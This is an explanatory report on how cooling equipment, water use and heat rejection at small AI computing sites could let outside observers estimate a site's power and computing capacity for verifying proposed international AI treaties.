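# Cooling equipment, water use and heat rejection at small AI computing sites: what outsiders can see and measure

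## Why would anyone look at the cooling of a small AI site?

An AI computing site is a building, room or container full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. The chips turn electricity into heat. A cooling system carries the heat outdoors and releases it into the air, or less often into a river or a neighbour's heating pipes. Most of the equipment that releases the heat stands on the roof or beside the wall. An outsider can therefore sometimes photograph the fans, measure a warm surface or read a water permit, and roughly estimate how much power the machines use.

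The largest AI sites are fairly easy to spot by their cooling. Satellite pictures of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, show rows of cooling machines around the buildings. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, treats such campuses as hard to hide for that reason. Small sites are harder to spot this way. They have about 0.1 to 10 megawatts (MW) of *IT power*, the electrical power that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling, lighting and other building loads. A single cabinet can reach the bottom of that range. Epoch AI notes that one current Nvidia rack, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 processors that draw more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times the load of an ordinary server rack.

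### Who would be searching, and for what

An *undeclared site* is one that a law or agreement requires somebody to report but that nobody has reported. No treaty limits AI computing yet, so the treaty verifier is still hypothetical. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could give each country more confidence that the other is keeping to shared safety commitments, and so let them agree on more.

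Draft treaties give an idea of how much computing a verifier would have to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft would ban training runs that perform more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) and put those above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP under monitoring.

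Nobody can count operations inside computers they don't know about, so the draft also limits how many chips may be kept together unmonitored. The limit is measured in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Scher and colleagues put that performance at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) rates one H100 as three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or networked together, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. MIRI has since widened the limit to count the chips' memory as well as their speed, and its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the change.

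Scher and colleagues set the cutoff at 16 H100s because they consider a cluster that size slow enough to leave alone. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that reach half their peak speed, it would need 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not cross the cutoff by accident. Scher and colleagues concede that enforcement at this level would be hard, and that even clusters somewhat under 100 chips may be difficult to find.

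Other drafts are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. The strictest would require monitoring from 16 H100s. Two others would require a licence, one from 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second (about 100 H100s) and the other from 10<sup>18</sup> (about 1,000 H100s). The fourth limits only the total size of a training run. The two licensing thresholds fall within the range of small sites, and the monitoring threshold falls below it.

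There is also reason to expect the lines to move down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. The paper adds that a state could split one large training run across several sites, for example twenty with 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000.

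Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, while most data centres hold none (by the estimate they cite, over 80% of data-centre power in 2024 went to other work). They also doubt that an outsider could reliably find a 5,000-chip site that a state wanted to keep secret. But a register that starts at the factory on the day a treaty takes effect would miss every chip already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide, its researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owning company and had identified the facilities that house only about 15%. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten treat the search for hidden capacity as a separate problem, and why *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*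 (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calls it a central challenge for verification. If chip tracking works once the treaty is in force, the search matters mostly at the start. Cooling evidence therefore has a fairly narrow use, which is to help find or rule out buildings that might house chips sold before tracking began.

### The energy balance

A computer does no lasting mechanical work. It moves charge around, the charge meets resistance, and the energy ends up as warmth in the metal. Fans push air, but the air slows down again and warms the room. Signals that leave through optical fibre carry away a negligible amount. For the whole site, then:

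electrical power in = heat out + heat building up inside

The last term cannot stay large for long, because the equipment would overheat. A tank of chilled water can delay the release of some heat by a few hours, but the term averages close to zero over several days. So the heat a site rejects is very nearly equal to the power it uses, and an outsider who could measure that heat could closely estimate the site's electricity use.

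The meter covers the whole building, though, and the cooling machines, pumps, transformers and lights also draw power that also turns into heat. The usual measure of this overhead is *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the total power or energy of the facility divided by that of the IT equipment. Hence:

heat out ≈ IT power × PUE

If a site rejects 1.3 MW of heat and we assume a PUE of 1.3, we estimate that its servers and network draw 1 MW. They would actually draw 1.18 MW if the PUE were 1.1, or 0.81 MW if it were 1.6. (These PUE values are illustrative.) An error of about 20% from this source is tolerable when the question is whether a site has 1 MW or 10. Koopmanschap and Barten skip the PUE correction and treat the heat load as equal to the power of the computing equipment, which is good enough for sorting sites by size.

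The balance measures only the power in use, and an owner may have installed much more than that. Chips that are switched off reject no heat, so the balance does not include them, however a treaty would count them.

### Three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse detection at 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They allow about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which gives sizes of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1 MW. The training times below come from Scher and colleagues and use the same assumptions as their figure for 16 chips.

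| Size in H100-equivalents | IT power, and roughly the heat | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (monitored) | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (banned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.2 days | 117 days |

Even the smallest of these could break the proposed ban in about four months, at least on paper.

The figure of 1 kW per H100 is approximate. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, and the processors, power supplies and switches it needs use more. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and networking, or 1.5 kW each. Scher and Thiergart allow about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. A site with 1 MW of IT power might therefore hold from about 670 to 1,000 H100s.

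That spread is small beside the change from one generation of chips to the next. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page on a Google campus in Nebraska, estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power as of September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Dividing one by the other gives 1.19 kW of heat per H100-equivalent now and 0.44 kW then. These are averages over old and new buildings together. The log of construction on the same page allows the sum for each building separately, and there the fall is steeper:

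| Building | In operation | H100-equivalents added | IT power added | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 79 MW | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 79 MW | 0.71 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 79 MW | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 79 MW | 0.20 |

The heat released per unit of computing falls tenfold from the first building to the last, a span of a little over four years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of 1.6 times a year in performance per watt for AI chips in general, so Omaha's rate looks ordinary.

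I would not lean on the exact figures, a cautious reader might say, and with reason.

Epoch AI infers the chip types and assigns every building the same 79 MW, based partly on a model that estimates power from cooling equipment. Its only evidence for buildings 4 and 5 is cleared land. Epoch AI also defines the H100-equivalent by 8-bit operations, of which an H100 performs about 1,970 trillion per second according to the page's totals, while Scher and colleagues define it by 16-bit operations. A chip designed to favour 8-bit arithmetic therefore counts as more H100-equivalents under Epoch AI's definition.

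Heat per unit of computing is still clearly falling, and this applies to small sites too, because it depends mainly on the chips and servers and hardly at all on the size of the campus. A small site may run older chips or another make, so it could fall anywhere in the table. With hardware like that projected for building 5, a site with 1 MW of IT power would hold about 5,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,000. On the same hardware, the 100 H100-equivalents at which one draft would require a licence would draw about 20 kW, and the 16 in the MIRI draft would draw about 3 kW, as much as a domestic oven. A class of site defined in megawatts will therefore look the same over the years while the computing inside it grows.

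### What an outsider can collect

Outdoor equipment is the easiest evidence to get. Its number and size indicate how much heat the site could reject, which is an upper limit on its power, since operators install spare machines and sometimes build for chips that have yet to arrive. Epoch AI's log for Omaha has entries of this kind: three cooling towers in place at building 2 in July 2024, fans on two towers at building 3 in October 2025. (A cooling tower cools water by letting part of it evaporate into a stream of air.)

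Equipment can stand idle, so an observer also wants signs that it is running. When it runs, its fans turn and its surfaces grow warm. A sensor for *thermal infrared*, the radiation that objects emit at ordinary temperatures, can detect the warmth. In cold weather a tower may also produce a *plume*, a visible cloud of droplets that forms where its moist exhaust meets cooler air. This evidence can easily be missing, even at a very large site. In the Omaha log, Epoch AI dated the start of building 1 from the state of the construction, six months after the roof was complete, and not from any observed heat.

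Cooling can also produce records, such as water bills, wastewater discharge permits and cooling tower permits. For Omaha, Epoch AI used a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers. These documents can link a machine in a photograph to a name, an address and a capacity. However, they exist only where the equipment uses water or emits something that an authority regulates, and a permit shows only what the owner is allowed to do, which may differ from actual use.

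No amount of this evidence identifies the chips, because a kilowatt from an H100 warms the air exactly as much as a kilowatt from a bank's servers or a cryptocurrency mining machine. The heat also doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving an existing one (answering users' requests), a distinction that matters under the MIRI draft, which would ban large training runs but allow much of the serving. A site's owner and user can also differ. At Omaha, Epoch AI lists Google as the owner and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as speculative.

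Even if an observer knows that a building holds 1 MW of running computers, it may contain no AI chips, 800 H100s or the equivalent of 5,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors in to find out. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) likewise expect satellite and infrared images to help find hidden data centres, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

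## How does each cooling system get rid of heat, and what does it leave outdoors?

Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler. A chip at 70°C is hotter than the outdoor air on any day of the year, so it could warm that air if a cooling system carried the heat outside without losing too many degrees on the way. Cooling systems differ mainly in how many degrees they lose. If a system loses too many, a refrigeration machine has to use electricity to raise the temperature again.

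*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes three loops that carry heat away from the chips. In the first, air or a liquid flows past the chips in the rack and warms up. It passes its heat to a second loop, usually water, which runs through the building. A third loop carries the heat outdoors and releases it. Heat exchangers connect the loops. They are stacks of metal plates or tubes that keep two fluids apart while heat passes through the metal, and each one needs a temperature difference of a few degrees between the fluids. Small sites can have fewer loops, and the smallest may need only an air conditioner.

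### Liquid cooling stops at the wall

News reports and brochures often call a site "liquid-cooled", a term that describes only the loop inside the rack. In *direct-to-chip liquid cooling*, liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. In *immersion cooling*, the whole server sits in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. Either way, the liquid comes back warm and equipment outdoors has to cool it. Knowing that a site uses direct-to-chip cooling does not tell an outsider whether that equipment is a dry cooler, a chiller or a cooling tower.

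Most liquid-cooled servers also need some air cooling. In the usual arrangement, described in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), cold plates cool the processors and air cools the parts that draw less power. According to Coles, Ellsworth and Martinez (2011), in *"Hot" for Warm Water Cooling*, the liquid removes 90% or more of the heat. At a site with 1 MW of heat, that leaves up to 100 kW for the air, about the capacity of one large computer-room air conditioner. An observer may therefore see two kinds of equipment beside the same building. The newest hardware may not need air cooling. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (2026), its Rubin servers are the first in which liquid cools every component and no fans remain.

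### How much air it takes, and how cool the weather lets it get

Suppose that the servers in a building give off 1 MW of heat and that outdoor air carries it away, warming by 10 kelvin (K) as it does so. A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1°C. The airflow is the heat divided by the air's density, its specific heat and the temperature rise:

1,000,000 W / (1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg·K × 10 K) ≈ 83 m³/s

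That much air would fill a room of 5 by 5.5 metres, with a 3-metre ceiling, every second. The 10 K rise is a reasonable assumption. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb of 165 to 170 cubic feet per minute per kilowatt for the airflow inside air-cooled servers. For 1 MW this comes to about 79 m³/s, which implies a rise of 10.5 K. For the same temperature rise, water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as an equal volume of air, so 24 litres of water per second would carry the same heat.

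Weather limits how cold each machine can make its coolant. For a machine that only blows air, the limit is the *dry-bulb temperature*, the ordinary air temperature in a forecast. For a machine that evaporates water, the limit is the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air. Evaporation cools the thermometer, and cools it more when the air is dry.

Real machines stop a few degrees short of the limit, and engineers call this gap the *approach*. Coles and colleagues allowed 5.5 K for a dry cooler and just under 4 K for a cooling tower. They also listed the temperatures that 16 US locations exceed for only about 35 hours a year. These are 36.0°C dry-bulb and 26.7°C wet-bulb in Houston, and 35.1°C and 18.5°C in Albuquerque, which is in the desert. A dry cooler would cool water to about the same temperature in both cities, while a tower could make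 water about 8 degrees colder in Albuquerque than in Houston.

### Packaged air conditioners

An air conditioner moves heat from a cool room to warmer outdoor air by changing the pressure of a fluid called the refrigerant. At low pressure, the refrigerant boils and takes in heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside. The vapour gives up its heat in the condenser, a coil with a fan, and turns back into liquid. A valve lowers the pressure and the cycle starts again. The machine's *coefficient of performance* (COP) is the heat it removes divided by the electricity it uses. That electricity also ends up as heat outdoors.

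Ontiveros and colleagues describe the version common in old or very small data centres. Each indoor unit removes up to 100 kW and has its own condenser outside. Our 1 MW site would need at least ten such pairs, plus spares, while a 0.1 MW site, at the bottom of the range, might need only one or two. The outdoor units are much like those behind a supermarket or office block.

Ontiveros and colleagues call the efficiency of these units low but give no figure. With an illustrative COP of 3, removing 1 MW of heat would take about 330 kW of electricity, and the condensers would release 1.33 MW. Air temperature limits these units gradually. On a hot day the compressor has to raise the refrigerant to a higher pressure, which takes more power, and the manufacturer rates the unit only up to a certain air temperature.

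### Air-cooled chillers

An air-cooled chiller runs the same cycle in a single outdoor machine, but cools water for the whole building instead of air for one room. The largest model in a catalogue that Ontiveros and colleagues cite has 18 fans and removes up to 2 MW of heat. When the outside air is 35°C, the chiller draws 500 kW to cool water from 30°C to 20°C, a COP of 4.

A machine half that size would handle our 1 MW, with nine fans and 250 kW of electricity. The fans would have to release 1.25 MW of heat, which takes about 104 m³/s of air warmed by 10 K, or 11.5 m³/s per fan. In cool weather the compressor slows down, and on some models it stops.

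The 250 kW adds 0.25 to the site's PUE on that hot day, before counting pumps and other losses. Operators size outdoor equipment for the worst weather, so estimates of IT power based on that equipment have to use the hot-day PUE, not the annual average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The 1.4 figure is the more sensible starting point for most small sites.

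### Dry coolers, with and without spray

A dry cooler works like a car radiator and has no compressor. Warm coolant flows through finned tubes, fans blow outdoor air across them, and the coolant returns to the building at least about 5 degrees warmer than that air. Ontiveros and colleagues report that the largest units have a capacity of up to 2 MW and more than 20 fans. At that ratio, 1 MW of cooling takes at least ten fans, each moving about 8.3 m³/s.

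The footprint depends on how closely the manufacturer packs the fans. Assuming a typical product gives each fan a bay 1.2 to 1.5 metres square, ten fans cover 14 to 23 m², or one to two parking spaces. An operator who wants a complete backup set would install twenty fans on twice the area. A 10 MW site needs more than 100 fans, and a single fan could be enough at 0.1 MW.

Cooling without a compressor uses much less electricity. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled liquid-cooled data centres in 57 cities and found a best-practice PUE of 1.07 to 1.08 when the chillers never run. They attribute 0.02 of this to power supplies, distribution and lighting, which leaves about 50 to 60 kW for fans and pumps per megawatt of IT power. That is about a fifth or a quarter of what the air-cooled chiller would use on a hot day. They had the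 largest AI data centres in mind, and a small site with ordinary pumps would probably have a higher PUE, but leaving out the compressor saves electricity at any size.

On a few hot afternoons a year, a dry cooler can fail to remove enough heat. One remedy is *adiabatic* cooling, which wets the air before it reaches the coil. Water trickles over pads in front of the coil or sprays from nozzles, and as it evaporates, the air cools towards the wet-bulb temperature. If the pads close 70% of the gap between the air temperature and the wet-bulb temperature (an illustrative figure), air at 35.1°C in Albuquerque would reach the coil at about 23.5°C. In Houston, air at 36.0°C would fall only to about 29.5°C. The fans are the same as on a dry cooler, so an observer sees only the added pads and water pipe. The spray is off for most of the year, so water use is seasonal.

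Besides spray, Coles and colleagues list other remedies, including a chiller for the hottest hours, a store of cold water, and slowing the servers or switching some off. A small site could choose to slow or switch off servers and have only dry coolers outdoors.

### Evaporative towers with water-cooled chillers

In an evaporative cooling tower, warm water falls through a honeycomb-like filling while a fan draws air up through it. Part of the water evaporates and takes heat from the rest, which collects at the bottom. Many conventional data centres combine a tower with a water-cooled chiller, which moves heat from the building's water to the tower's water. This chiller needs less energy than an air-cooled one because the tower's water is usually cooler than the outdoor air.

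Ontiveros and colleagues put the COP of a water-cooled chiller at about 7, so removing 1 MW of heat takes about 140 kW of electricity, plus power for the pumps and the tower's fan. The tower releases both the heat and the chiller's power, about 1.14 MW in total. A COP of 7 fits Epoch AI's estimate that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

Water-cooled chillers generally stand indoors, so only the cooling tower is visible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). For 1 MW, the tower would be small; Ontiveros and colleagues give 7 to 8 MW for a typical large one. At Google's Omaha campus, Epoch AI counted seven towers on one building, with 14 fans in total, each 5.5 metres across. It estimated that they could release 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. If a small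 tower released as much heat per square metre of fan, it would need one fan about 1.5 metres across to release 1.14 MW. The dry cooler's ten fans, at an assumed 0.9 metres each, have about three and a half times that area. This scaling is rough, since small towers may be less efficient, but a tower clearly needs less fan area than a dry cooler, because moist air carries away far more heat than the same amount of dry air.

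Evaporation can also make a tower's exhaust cooler than the surrounding air. Richland, in Washington State, has the highest dry-bulb temperature on Coles and colleagues' list, at 37.5°C, and a wet-bulb temperature of 22.3°C. A tower there could cool water to about 26°C. If the water came back 6 K warmer, at 32°C, the air leaving the tower could not be much hotter than that, so it would be cooler than the 37.5°C air around it.

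Some sites have cooling towers but no chillers. Ontiveros and colleagues mention a large Google campus in Belgium that works this way. Without chillers, the electricity overhead drops to about that of a dry cooler.

### Rivers, lakes and the sea

A site beside water can pump it through a heat exchanger and return it a little warmer. Removing 1 MW of heat while warming the water by 5 K takes a flow of 48 litres per second, which fits through a pipe 20 centimetres wide at ordinary pumping speed. The limit is the water's temperature, which changes more slowly than the air's. If the water is cold enough, the cooling system uses electricity only for pumps; otherwise it also needs a chiller.

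Cooling with water from a natural source, such as the sea, leaves the least equipment visible outdoors: an intake, an outfall and perhaps a pump house, but no cooling fans. Ontiveros and colleagues report that Google cools a data centre in Finland with seawater. The warm discharge can harm aquatic life, and Epoch AI notes that the Clean Water Act regulates it in the United States. A legal site there would therefore leave a record, even with no cooling equipment on its roof.

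### Outdoor air straight through the building

Some buildings have no separate cooling machines outdoors because they cool the servers directly with outdoor air. Ontiveros and colleagues describe such designs at Microsoft and Meta. Fans pull filtered air through the walls, the servers warm it, and more fans blow it out through the roof. On hot days the operator evaporates water into the incoming air, so water use is seasonal here too.

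Amazon's standard data centre seems to work in a similar way. Epoch AI notes that it has no obvious cooling fans outside yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, but expects the design to become less practical as racks draw more power. It remains practical for a small site with air-cooled servers. A 1 MW site needs about 79 m³ of air per second. If the air enters at 2 metres per second, an illustrative speed, the openings need a total area of about 40 m², roughly that of four double garage doors. Someone in the street could notice openings that large even if they weren't visible in satellite images.

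### Why warmer coolant removes machines

For years, operators kept data centres cold. If the chips can accept warmer coolant, a dry cooler can supply it on hotter days, and more sites can do without a chiller or tower. ASHRAE, the American engineering society whose guidelines the industry follows, sorts liquid-cooled equipment by the warmest building water it accepts. The classes are now W17, W27, W32, W40, W45 and W+, with the numbers in degrees Celsius. According to the data-centre supplier Upsite, ASHRAE added W40 because several manufacturers were designing for about 40°C and few could run steadily above 45°C.

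The coolant temperatures that chips accept are rising. Fortune (2026) quotes Chien, who directs a computing research centre, as saying that the industry standard is 30°C. The personal technology site manishklach, a weaker source than a data sheet, gives a supply temperature of 35°C for Nvidia's 2025 Blackwell GB300 systems. Nvidia states that coolant can enter its 2026 Rubin systems at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. Zhang and colleagues report a claim by Frore Systems, which makes cold plates, that its product can run current Nvidia chips on coolant at 53°C.

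The table below uses the list of 16 US locations to show roughly how much these steps matter. It subtracts the approach of a dry cooler, 5.5 K, from each coolant temperature and counts the locations where the air stays below the result for all but 35 hours a year. Many sites have another heat exchanger between the building's water and the racks, inside a cabinet called a coolant distribution unit. Sty, in *Designing for AI Workloads* (2026), calls these units commonplace in dense liquid-cooled rooms. The right-hand columns also subtract the 2.8 K that Coles and colleagues allow for such a unit.

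| Coolant entering the rack | Warmest outdoor air, no distribution unit | Locations where a dry cooler is enough | Warmest outdoor air, with distribution unit | Locations where a dry cooler is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 24.5°C | 0 of 16 | 21.7°C | 0 of 16 |
| 35°C | 29.5°C | 1 of 16 | 26.7°C | 0 of 16 |
| 40°C | 34.5°C | 9 of 16 | 31.7°C | 2 of 16 |
| 45°C | 39.5°C | 16 of 16 | 36.7°C | 14 of 16 |

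A difference of ten degrees changes the number of places where a dry cooler can work from almost none to almost all. These counts are probably slightly too high, because the weather data come from a 2009 handbook and summers have warmed since. They also show that a single heat exchanger between the dry cooler and the racks can determine whether the cooler can work at a site, which is easy to miss in claims about a "45-degree" system. Masanet's estimate that such a system works in outdoor air of up to 40°C assumes that the dry cooler feeds the racks directly.

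Zhang and colleagues calculate that with coolant at 45°C, dry coolers would be enough for 99.5% of the year on 77% of the Earth's land area. At 40°C the share is 71%. Dry coolers would need coolant at 49°C to work in every climate, while cooling towers would need 33°C. Land area is a poor guide to where people build data centres, because it includes places like Siberia, and a share weighted by population could be quite different.

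Coolant this warm needs cold plates that transfer heat well. In the 2011 design of Coles and colleagues, the chip ran 0.175 K hotter than its coolant for every watt, which was acceptable for an 85-watt processor. On the same plate, a 700-watt H100 would run more than 120 K hotter than its coolant and would fail. Zhang and colleagues find that warm coolant also raises the power that the servers themselves draw, so the coolant temperature that gives the best PUE does not always give the lowest electricity use.

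Chillers may also remain on site where they hardly ever run. Nvidia allows for their use during perhaps 1% of the year in some climates, or about 88 hours, but they stand outside all year and look the same when idle.

Much of this does not apply to the chips that a treaty verifier would be looking for, which were sold before tracking began. Many of them are H100s in air-cooled servers. Nvidia's own H100 server accepts air at 5°C to 30°C, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. If a water loop cools that air, the water can be no warmer than 21°C, allowing for the 9 K difference that Coles and colleagues give for the heat exchanger between air and water. A dry cooler could supply water that cool only when the outdoor air is below about 15.5°C. In warmer weather the site needs a chiller or a cooling tower, unless the operator rebuilds the servers with cold plates or blows outdoor air straight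 through the room.

### What the neighbours hear

Outdoor fans, which are separate from the fans inside the servers, make most of the noise heard outside. Nvidia's figure of 85 decibels or more for a traditional data centre describes noise in the server room, which the walls largely contain. The dry coolers that serve fanless Rubin servers still have fans.

Ten fans, each with a sound power of 85 dB(A), a decibel scale weighted for human hearing, would have a combined sound power of 95 dB(A), because ten equal sources add 10 decibels. The 85 dB(A) figure is assumed for illustration and does not come from a product sheet. At 100 metres over hard, open ground, the level would be roughly 47 dB(A), which is audible on a quiet night but easily masked by traffic noise.

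Fan speed affects noise more than the number of fans does. By a common engineering rule, halving the speed lowers the noise by about 15 decibels, which would bring the example down to 32. It also cuts the fan's power use to about an eighth, since power rises with the cube of speed. Operators therefore have good reason to slow their fans whenever the weather allows, so the same dry cooler can be much louder in July than in January. Chillers add the steady hum of a compressor, and cooling towers add the sound of falling water.

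### The trade between water and machinery

A site that stops using evaporative cooling no longer has steady water use for outsiders to detect, but it needs more electricity or more outdoor space. For 1 MW, replacing the tower and water-cooled chiller with an air-cooled chiller takes about 110 kW more power on a hot day. A dry cooler with warm coolant uses less electricity than either chiller system, but needs about three and a half times the fan area of the tower. A larger dry cooler brings its coolant closer to the air temperature but takes up still more space.

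Small sites probably tend to use dry cooling. A cooling tower typically needs its own water treatment, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. That is a heavier burden for a 1 MW site than for a 100 MW one. Chillers and dry coolers come fully assembled in units of 2 MW or less.

The table compares the systems for 1 MW of server heat, not counting spare machines. The exhaust temperatures assume the air warms by 10 K.

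| System | Outdoor equipment | Electricity for cooling | Noise | Exhaust temperature | Water use | Possible plume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged air conditioners | 10 or more condensers | About 330 kW (assumed COP of 3) | Many small fans, often compressors | About 10 K above outdoor air | No | No |
| Air-cooled chiller | Half of an 18-fan machine | 250 kW at 35°C, plus pumps | Fans and compressor hum | About 10 K above outdoor air | No | No |
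| Dry cooler | At least 10 fans on 14 to 23 m² | 50 to 60 kW at best | Fans, quieter in cool weather | About 10 K above outdoor air | No, after the first filling | No |
| Dry cooler with spray | The same fans, with pads or nozzles | Similar to a dry cooler | Fans | Close to outdoor air while spraying | Seasonal | Unlikely, as it sprays in hot weather |
| Tower with water-cooled chiller | One fan about 1.5 m across; chiller indoors | About 140 kW, plus pumps and tower fan | Fan and falling water | Can be below outdoor air in dry heat | Yes | Yes, mostly in cold or damp weather |
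| River, lake or sea | Intake, outfall, perhaps a pump house | Pumps, and a chiller if the water is warm | Little | Discharged water about 5 K above its source | Yes, but returned | Unlikely |
| Outdoor air through the building | Wall openings and exhaust fans | Fans | Fans | About 10 K above incoming air | Seasonal | Unlikely |

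## What can an overhead photograph of cooling equipment reveal?

Each type of cooling system needs a fairly predictable amount of outdoor machinery per megawatt, so an analyst can count the machines in an overhead photograph and estimate how much heat they could remove. Epoch AI does this for the largest AI campuses and publishes its method. The method works best for estimating the size of a building already known to be a data centre. Finding an unknown site from photographs is harder, and there is little evidence that anyone can do it below 10 MW.

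### From fans to megawatts

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of the researchers, explains that the group looks at cooling because it often has little direct information about a site's power. Once it has estimated the power, it can estimate the amount of computing and the cost of construction.

Analysts first identify the type of equipment. Cooling machines usually sit on the roof or along the walls and look like rectangular boxes with fans on top. In some pictures the fans appear only as dark holes. A cooling tower has a few large fans in a row, while an air-cooled chiller has many small ones in a grid. Backup diesel generators also stand beside the building in rows of long boxes, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that they lack these fans. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI saw rows of boxes with 24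 fans each and concluded that they were air-cooled chillers.

Next, the analysts count the machines and the fans on each one. They also measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space each machine takes up by counting pixels and multiplying by the width of ground that one pixel covers.

Analysts then convert these features into an estimate of cooling capacity. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that gives the typical capacity of a machine with certain visible features. For air-cooled chillers, the formula uses the number of fans. Fan count and capacity are strongly related, probably because each fan pulls air through a similar area of coil, so twice as many fans remove about twice as much heat. Cooling towers have a separate formula.

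Two short calculations complete the estimate:

IT power = capacity per machine × number of machines / cooling overhead

total power of the site = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* is the total heat the cooling system must remove, divided by the heat from the IT equipment. It is somewhat above 1 because power supplies and lights also warm the building. The peak PUE is higher because it also includes the electricity the cooling machines use.

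Suppose a photograph shows one air-cooled chiller with nine fans beside a small building. At about 111 kW per fan, the ratio of the catalogue chiller described earlier, it should remove 1 MW of heat. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the IT power is 0.91 MW. With Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4 for ordinary operators, the whole site could draw about 1.3 MW.

The chiller formula should apply fairly well to small sites, because large campuses mostly use the same machines in larger numbers. At 111 kW per fan, one of the 24-fan chillers in Abilene would remove about 2.7 MW, which would suit a site in the middle of the small range. The tower formula is less certain to apply, because a single fan at Google's Omaha campus releases more heat than an entire 10 MW site produces.

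### The towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its tower formula with the Omaha building whose seven towers it rated at 210.5 MW. A permit document provides a check, though it gives a flow of water instead of an amount of heat. The nominal flow is 144,480 US gallons a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts. Hence:

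144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by 0.6%.

The match with the permit confirms that Epoch AI judged the size of the towers correctly, but it doesn't establish how much heat the building produces. Calculating heat from a flow of water requires knowing how many degrees the water cools, and the convention is to assume 10 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 5.6 K. If the water in these towers cooled by 4 K, the same flow would release only about 150 MW.

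That amount may be much smaller. On its page about the campus, Epoch AI assigns each building 79 MW of IT power, less than 40% of the capacity of the seven towers. The page doesn't explain the difference. Part of it could be heat from the electricity that chillers use, which the towers also have to release. The conventional tower ton allows a fifth of its capacity for this heat. If that allowance applies in Omaha, the towers can remove 169 MW from the building itself, which is still more than twice 79 MW. Spare towers or room for future chips could account for more of the difference.

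Dividing 210.5 MW by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives about 190 MW of IT power, 2.4 times the figure that Epoch AI finally chose. A correct fan count is evidently not enough on its own to estimate IT power.

### How far off are the estimates?

Epoch AI reports that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1 MW, that means a four-in-five chance that the true value is between about 0.7 and 1.4 MW. Product specifications allow larger errors, because the same machine can remove from half to twice as much heat as the formula predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In 2025, according to 404 Media, Epoch AI attributed this variation to fan speed, which a still photograph does not show.

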